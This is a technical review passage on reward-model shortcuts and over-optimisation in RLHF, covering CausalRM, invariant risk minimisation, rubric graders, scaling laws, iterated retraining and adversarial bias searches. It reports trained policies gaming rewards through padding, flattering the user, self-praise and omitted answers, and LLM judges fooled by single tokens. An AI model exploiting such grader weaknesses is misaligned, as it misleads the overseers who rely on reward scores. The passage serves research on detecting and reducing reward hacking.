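In the last test, the researchers changed only the final number in a correct solution. InfoRM lowered the solution's score in fewer than a third of cases, so its scores apparently depended little on whether the answer was right. A policy trained with InfoRM often left out the final answer, and its accuracy on the five new mathematics datasets fell from 80.0% to 49.9%. With CausalRM, accuracy rose to 89.6%.

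In the planted-opening tests, 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data have "Sure, here is the response:" added at the start. If the additions are independent, only the chosen answer has the opening in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected one has it in 4%. The opening is therefore strong evidence of which answer was chosen. A Bradley–Terry model that fits these data perfectly gives it a bonus of ln(64/4), or about 2.8 points, and a model that ignores it fits the training data worse.

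CausalRM's robustness must therefore come from the other terms in its loss. The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, don't show which term matters most. Compression without the split gives about two thirds of the gain on the original dialogue data. But removing the limit on z_c alone lowers performance on that data by only 0.5 points, so it's unclear why z_c ends up with so little information about the opening.

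CausalRM beat distribution matching and ODIN even though both were given the shortcut. Across groups of correct solutions of different lengths, CausalRM's average score had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 for distribution matching and 0.12 for ODIN. But the training data contained both the opening and the variation in length, and the researchers did not identify any shortcut that appears only in the new datasets.

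### What preference data cannot settle

Training data alone can't solve the boiling-point problem if the better answer in every pair is also longer, by exactly as much as it is better. If q is quality and s is length, every score wq + (1 − w)s then has the same loss, whether it measures quality (w = 1), length (w = 0) or a mixture. Compression doesn't help, because it only favours the feature that is easier to represent, which could well be length.

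If a shortcut always accompanies quality in the training data, we cannot tell from the data which of the two a reward model should keep. Choosing between them requires pairs in which the two differ, a label that identifies the shortcut, data sources in which their relationship varies, or an assumption about what should count. Even when the two differ, we can learn from the data only which feature influences labellers. If labellers prefer long answers, someone still has to decide whether length should count.

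In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) give two sets of conditions under which a model can recover the quality features. The first uses a measured stand-in for the shortcut, such as length. The stand-in must take at least two values, and changing it must shift the probability of every event that depends on the shortcut features. Ng and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a model can recover the largest set of hidden features independent of the stand-in, up to a reversible re-encoding.

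The second set of conditions uses the scores of several labellers instead of a stand-in. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden features, and the theorem recovers the features that all of them use. These are the quality features only if every labeller cares about every quality feature and no shortcut influences all of them. A shortcut that influences every labeller would be "indistinguishable from a true causal one". This is a serious limitation, because a mild preference for longer or more confident answers may be close to universal.

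Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a known shortcut, using small language models. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with distribution matching, and report each method's lowest accuracy as the shortcut's link to quality varied. When the shortcut was the opening "Yes, you are right.", the lowest accuracy was 63% for their method, 47% for the ordinary model and 54% for distribution matching. In a test on shoe reviews, where the training data linked positive reviews with colour and negative ones with size, the figures were 60%, 31% and 34%, respectively.

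The shoe reviews may also show a drawback of requiring independence. If every positive training review was about colour and every negative one about size, a feature independent of the topic would also be independent of whether the review was positive. That could explain why Ng and colleagues got only 60% accuracy, when guessing gives about 50%.

The CausalRM paper has a similar theorem, which assumes that the learned representation has the same distribution across several "environments", meaning data sources in which the shortcuts behave differently. But CausalRM trains on a single dataset, without environment labels or any term that enforces this condition, so the theorem doesn't show that the trained model has found the quality features.

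### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made environments the basis of a general training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM). The method needs data sorted by environment, but nobody has to name the shortcuts. IRM looks for a representation for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment.

Suppose the more accurate answer wins 75% of the time in each of two preference datasets, while the longer answer wins 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. For a Bradley–Terry model that uses only length, the best weight is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first dataset and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. No single final layer is best for both, so IRM rules out length. For a model that uses only accuracy, the best weight is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both datasets, so IRM allows accuracy, even though length predicts the labels better.

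The exact condition is hard to optimise. In practice, IRM multiplies the model's output by a number fixed at 1 and penalises any environment in which changing that number slightly would lower the loss:

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and f is the model's output.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. Digit shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Colour predicted it 80% or 90% of the time in the training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test set, and IRM reached 66.9%.

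The guarantees weaken as the number of shortcuts grows. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) showed that in a linear model, IRM generally needs more environments than there are independent shortcut dimensions. With fewer, a model can find a combination of shortcuts that satisfies IRM's invariance condition and fits the training data better than the quality features do. The paper also showed that a nonlinear model can look almost perfectly invariant in training but behave like a model trained without IRM on sufficiently different test data.

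IRM also has a weak record in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), written by two of IRM's four authors, compared 14 training methods on seven image benchmarks under the same conditions. None of them, including IRM, beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

Later work gets somewhat better results by making stronger assumptions. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes a more specific model of how environments differ and gives a different algorithm, for which the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of shortcut dimensions. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that invariance alone can fail when the quality features fully determine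 the label, and that limiting the information in the representation helps in such cases.

For reward models, separate preference datasets could serve as environments. The longer answer wins between 56% and 63% of the time in the open datasets mentioned earlier, so the best weight on length alone would range from 0.24 to 0.53. IRM could use this variation to reject length, but it would not remove a shortcut that all the datasets reward equally. The same limitation applies to shortcuts that all labellers share. Labellers also differ in how carefully they check facts, so the best weight on accuracy probably varies too, and IRM could reject accuracy for the same reason it rejects length.

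### Writing down what should count

Developers can also supply the missing information by stating what makes an answer good. CROME uses criteria for each prompt to construct training pairs, while a rubric-based grader applies written criteria directly to the answers it scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each prompt a weighted checklist and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each item. One version of the reward is

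Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Other generative graders write their own criteria. DeepSeek-GRM, a grader from 2025, writes principles for the prompt and then a critique of the answers before it gives scores.

With a rubric, developers have to name the quality features instead of the shortcuts. For the boiling-point question, one criterion could be "gives 212 °F", and a neatly formatted answer with the wrong temperature would fail it. Anything outside the criteria should earn nothing, which is a drawback when the rubric's writer forgot a real quality or couldn't put it into words.

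A shortcut can still affect the reward by influencing the grader's verdict on a criterion. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and formatting raises the chance of passing one of them, "explains clearly", from 60% to 80%. The expected reward rises by only 0.04. But if all of a policy's answers already meet the other four criteria, every difference in reward between them comes from that one, so GRPO would steadily reinforce formatting.

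Generative graders have shortcuts of their own. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked such graders whether answers matched a reference solution, but each answer was only a single colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Several graders, including leading commercial models, often accepted these as correct.

Rubrics can fail under optimisation too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on rubric scores, and the policy learned to open by complimenting the user's question and to praise its own answer. They had to add another rubric to penalise both behaviours.

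## Finding new shortcuts and retraining as they appear

Developers apply the remedies described so far before any policy trains against the reward model. As the policy trains, it moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and some of these have features that were too rare in the preference data for anyone to notice. Developers can collect such answers, label them and retrain the reward model. They usually have to repeat this, because the retrained model has its own errors and the next policy will move towards those.

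### What happens when the reward model never changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account of what goes wrong with a fixed reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

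The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This is called over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 16 answers gives a gold score of 0.99. The peak is 1.25, at about N = 1,400, and by N = 60,000 the score is down to 1.16. Most of the benefit comes early, and the later decline is easy to miss for anyone who sees only the proxy score.

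Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, answers with higher proxy scores would still have higher gold scores on average, though the gold score would rise by less than the proxy score. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as answers become more unusual. Shortcuts can produce errors like this. For example, a bonus for length does little harm among answers of ordinary length but a lot of harm once a policy writes answers ten times as long.

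Larger proxy reward models and more data both raised gold scores. A KL penalty helped no more than early stopping would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO-type methods also over-optimise, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

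How much would more preference data help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound for an idealised case in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A policy with a large KL budget and few comparisons behind its reward model has room to move but no information about where to go.

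Extra data helps only slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57% for a linear function of M. Plain log M fit almost as well, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than the exact curve.

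The theorem assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the answers' true rewards. Retraining on a policy's latest answers breaks this assumption, because earlier labels influence which answers the policy writes next. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive data collection to future work.

### Repeated rounds of labelling and retraining

Developers have retrained reward models in repeated rounds for years. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, they do this because the first reward model learns from the starting policy's answers, which mostly deserve low scores, so its scores become unreliable as the policy improves. New labels on the improved policy's answers supply the missing training data, but collecting them is slow and expensive.

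In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much each round of retraining helps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. They then trained a new proxy on the labels and trained the policy against it.

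Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant.

The best results came from training each proxy on all the pairs collected so far. Part of that advantage must come from having more data, since the fourth proxy had four times as many pairs as the first. But when Wolf and colleagues trained each proxy on only the newest 1,000 pairs, so that the fourth had no more data than the first, the policy still did much better. So where the pairs come from matters as well as how many there are. The experiment lacks one useful control, a proxy trained on 4,000 pairs that all come from the starting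 policy.

These results show that failures became smaller, but not whether they changed in kind, because a gold score falls in the same way whether a policy has become wordy or started putting "galactic" in every story. Wolf and colleagues raise the possibility that over-optimisation keeps returning in new forms. To check this, someone would have to read the answers and classify the errors.

Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimising a policy against it and then retraining on that policy's answers gives the same reward model. Theory guarantees steady convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make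 a very different answer the best one.

### Training a policy to find the errors

Ordinary policy training finds errors by accident. Developers can instead look for them deliberately, in a loop:

1. Search for answers that the reward model overrates.
2. Confirm that they really are bad.
3. Build pairs that correct the error.
4. Retrain, and search again.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate the whole loop of finding shortcuts and retraining. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. Strong disagreement between the two models replaces a human check. In a test where a gold model measured quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative one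 on the adversarial policy's answers (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of low quality only when it is large.

Each corrective pair ranks an ordinary answer above an adversarial one. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch.

They also ran the search against three leading reward models. The percentages are how often judges agreed that the higher-scoring answer was worse.

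| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Example of what it overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Answers that just repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Answers without punctuation |

Few developers would have listed missing punctuation as a suspected bias. The errors were also largely specific to each reward model. Answers that fooled one Nemotron model did not fool the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was only weak.

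After two rounds of retraining, the search no longer succeeded. This is good evidence that those errors became rarer, but the same kind of search produced both the training pairs and the test. A different search might still succeed. Ordinary policy training provides a more independent test. A policy trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. Its best score was only slightly higher, so the repair mostly delayed the decline.

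The adversarial policy also finds cruder errors than an ordinary policy. In the gold-model setting, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the best number of steps. By a strict standard, only 1 to 3% of its answers were serious failures, compared with over 90% for the adversarial policy. Most of the ordinary policy's answers were decent, with quirks such as too much formatting. Since the repaired reward model still held up longer, the crude and subtle errors presumably have something in common, but nobody has shown what it is.

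Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the adversarial answers are not very diverse. The reward model could also be overcorrecting, since the flawed answer loses in every pair.

### Using the reward model to guide the search

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses a reward model's own scores to find its errors. A language model writes answers of a known type, good or bad, while the scores steer its choice of words towards bad answers that the reward model overrates and good ones that it underrates. This avoids training a separate adversary by reinforcement learning.

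In one example, the prompt asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. The search produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, which the reward model scored at −1.21. The dataset's rejected answer, which described possible attacks, scored 2.08. This ranking is an error because the misspelled response still refuses the request.

Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best. They kept the variants that reversed the ranking and retrained on the old and new pairs together. With Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless dataset, the training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while RRM's procedure expanded it to 340,296.

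They then tested four edits on safety data: padding, and capitalising, repeating or misspelling the harmful words. On average, accuracy fell less with REFORM than with RRM or an ordinary reward model, although REFORM did slightly worse on capitalisation. That exception is surprising because the search had already found answers with strange capitals. This also means that some of the edits may not have been new to the model. Nobody deliberately added them to the training pairs, but the search may have, and the paper doesn't separate the edits the search found from those it missed.

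REFORM ran for only one round, so we don't know whether a second search would find fewer errors or different ones. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim general robustness. They acknowledge that generating every possible failure as text may be infeasible, and suggest that strong guarantees would need methods that work on the model's internal representation. But those methods also need some information about which features are shortcuts.

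### Describing the biases in words

Adv-RM and REFORM produce bad answers but don't identify what is wrong with them. *RewardExplainer* trains a language model to read two scored answers and describe what the reward model might be rewarding, such as restating the user's question. Another language model then adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

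Training on the results of these tests raised the share of descriptions that passed in both directions from 32% to 48% for one reward model, FsfairX. The share for descriptions by GPT-4o was 36%. More than half of the descriptions failed even after this training, so they still need to be tested.

The six suspected shortcuts this process found were padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, widening the scope of the answer, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Deciding what counts as a shortcut takes judgment. For example, "80–90% confident" is a shortcut if the numbers are made up but a quality feature if they are well founded. The search was also less open-ended than it seems, because the explainer's training data included two collections built around known reward-model biases, one of them from Bharadwaj and colleagues.

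For the repair, GPT-4o inserted one of the six behaviours into the rejected answer of an existing preference pair. The experiment compares these targeted pairs with the same number of ordinary preference pairs:

| Reward model | Test | Before | After ordinary pairs | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
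| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork (1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced between 60% and 71% of the improvement from targeted pairs. Without this control, a developer would have credited the bias search with improvement that came mostly from further training. Targeting mattered much more for FsfairX and RM-Mistral on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary pairs produced less than a third of the improvement. Neither kind of data made much difference for the Skywork model, which started out strongest.

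The advantage of targeted pairs is clearer for sycophancy. Retraining on ordinary pairs lowered accuracy on RewardHackBench's sycophancy items by 2 to 5 points for all three reward models. Targeted pairs gave higher accuracy than ordinary pairs for each model, though the Skywork model still scored lower than it had before retraining.

### Measuring shortcuts during training

DynaCF, the reweighting method described earlier, adapts within a single training run. Liu and colleagues average how much its edits change the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, then add a penalty for any edit that reverses the preference. The pair's weight is 1 minus this total, with a minimum of 0.1. For example, if removing the bullet points cuts an answer's lead from 2.0 to 1.6, the change is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

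The timing of the measurement turned out to be decisive. These are the results on RM-Bench with a 4-billion-parameter reward model:

| When training updates the weights | Overall | Wrong answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| Every 20% of training | 70.6% | 44.1% |
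| Every 5% of training | 72.6% | 48.4% |
| At every step | 73.1% | 50.0% |

Using an out-of-date measurement was worse than using none. Liu and colleagues explain that a model has not formed its shortcuts before training, so early scores lead the method to discount useful pairs and miss the ones that cause trouble later. This is a strong argument for measuring repeatedly, and it probably applies to other methods that filter pairs with an earlier model, such as RRM and CROME.

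But DynaCF adapts only the weights, while hand-written rules fix the list of edits in advance. It can therefore track how strongly a reward model relies on formatting or stock phrases, but it would never detect that the model overrates missing punctuation. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested the method by training a policy against the reward model.

### What each round costs

Every round needs a judge that can recognise the new errors, but real judges can share the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues avoid this problem because their gold model is correct by definition. Of the failures found in Llama-Nemotron 70B in the Adv-RM test, human judges confirmed 83% and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The gap arose partly because a language-model verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped, but a loop that relied on Llama 405B would still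 have discarded many real errors.

REFORM relies on a language model tuned to write good answers and does not independently check those answers before retraining. Pathmanathan and Huang used other models to check the answers' quality only when they evaluated the method. They suggest that developers could send the answers to human labellers for another round of preference collection. That would be safer, but it would bring back the expense that automation was meant to avoid.

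Shared errors also limit Adv-RM's search, which looks for disagreement between two reward models and so misses any answer that both overrate. Reward models often train on similar data with similar labellers, so both could easily prefer confident or flattering answers. The most widespread shortcuts may therefore be the hardest to find this way.

Retraining can also make a reward model less accurate on ordinary pairs. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned an existing reward model on the new failure pairs alone, its accuracy on ordinary pairs from one safety dataset fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, little better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal state raised this only to 52.3%. Training from scratch on the old and new pairs together gave 67.0%, which avoided most of the loss but required a full training run.

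Retraining on all the data collected so far takes more compute with every round. With 1,000 new pairs per round, four rounds process 10,000 pairs in total, or 4,000 if each round uses only the newest pairs. For Adv-RM, the search takes more compute than the retraining. Bukharin and colleagues report 672 GPU-hours for the full process with two rounds, compared with 224 for ordinary reward-model and policy training.

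A repair may also come too late. When Wolf and colleagues started each round with the policy from the previous one, the policy never recovered from early over-optimisation, and its average gold score in the last two rounds stayed at or below zero. Blending each over-optimised policy with the version it had started from worked better, but still failed in the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it discards whatever the policy had learned. Adversarial searches have the advantage that developers can run them before any real policy has exploited the error.

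### Adapting later or training more broadly at the start

There is fairly strong evidence that some adaptation is unavoidable. Each reward model has errors of its own, so a list compiled from one will not cover the next. DynaCF's results suggest that a model's shortcuts change even within one training run. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, new pairs from the current policy improved results without enlarging the training set, so the starting policy's answers lacked something the reward model needed to learn.

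Broader initial training can still make failures rarer. Gao and colleagues found less over-optimisation with larger reward models and more data. CROME's best-of-N results also support this, since its lead over RRM held as selection became stronger. Bukharin and colleagues describe RRM, which involves no search, as a strong baseline in their policy tests, although training with Adv-RM stayed stable for longer. They consider the two approaches complementary.

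No published comparison gives both approaches the same budget. REFORM used about a seventh as many training pairs as RRM, but that count excludes the work of preparing the language models and running the search. Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, while RRM would have needed roughly 260 to 380 in the same setting if training time grows in proportion to the data. The *RewardExplainer* control matches the number of pairs, but it uses ordinary preference data instead of pairs built for breadth and doesn't account for the work of finding the biases.

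On this evidence, a developer would do best to start with broad training and then search for the shortcuts it missed. By weakening some shortcuts, broad training leaves fewer for the search to find and a judge to confirm. The search can also find features that nobody thought to vary in training, such as missing punctuation.

Developers could also combine the two approaches more closely than any of these experiments did. Adv-RM, REFORM and *RewardExplainer* all turn what they find into pairs with a winner and a loser, which risks overcorrection. Once a search has identified a feature, developers could instead build neutral pairs that differ in little besides that feature. Training on those pairs would cover the new shortcut without that risk.
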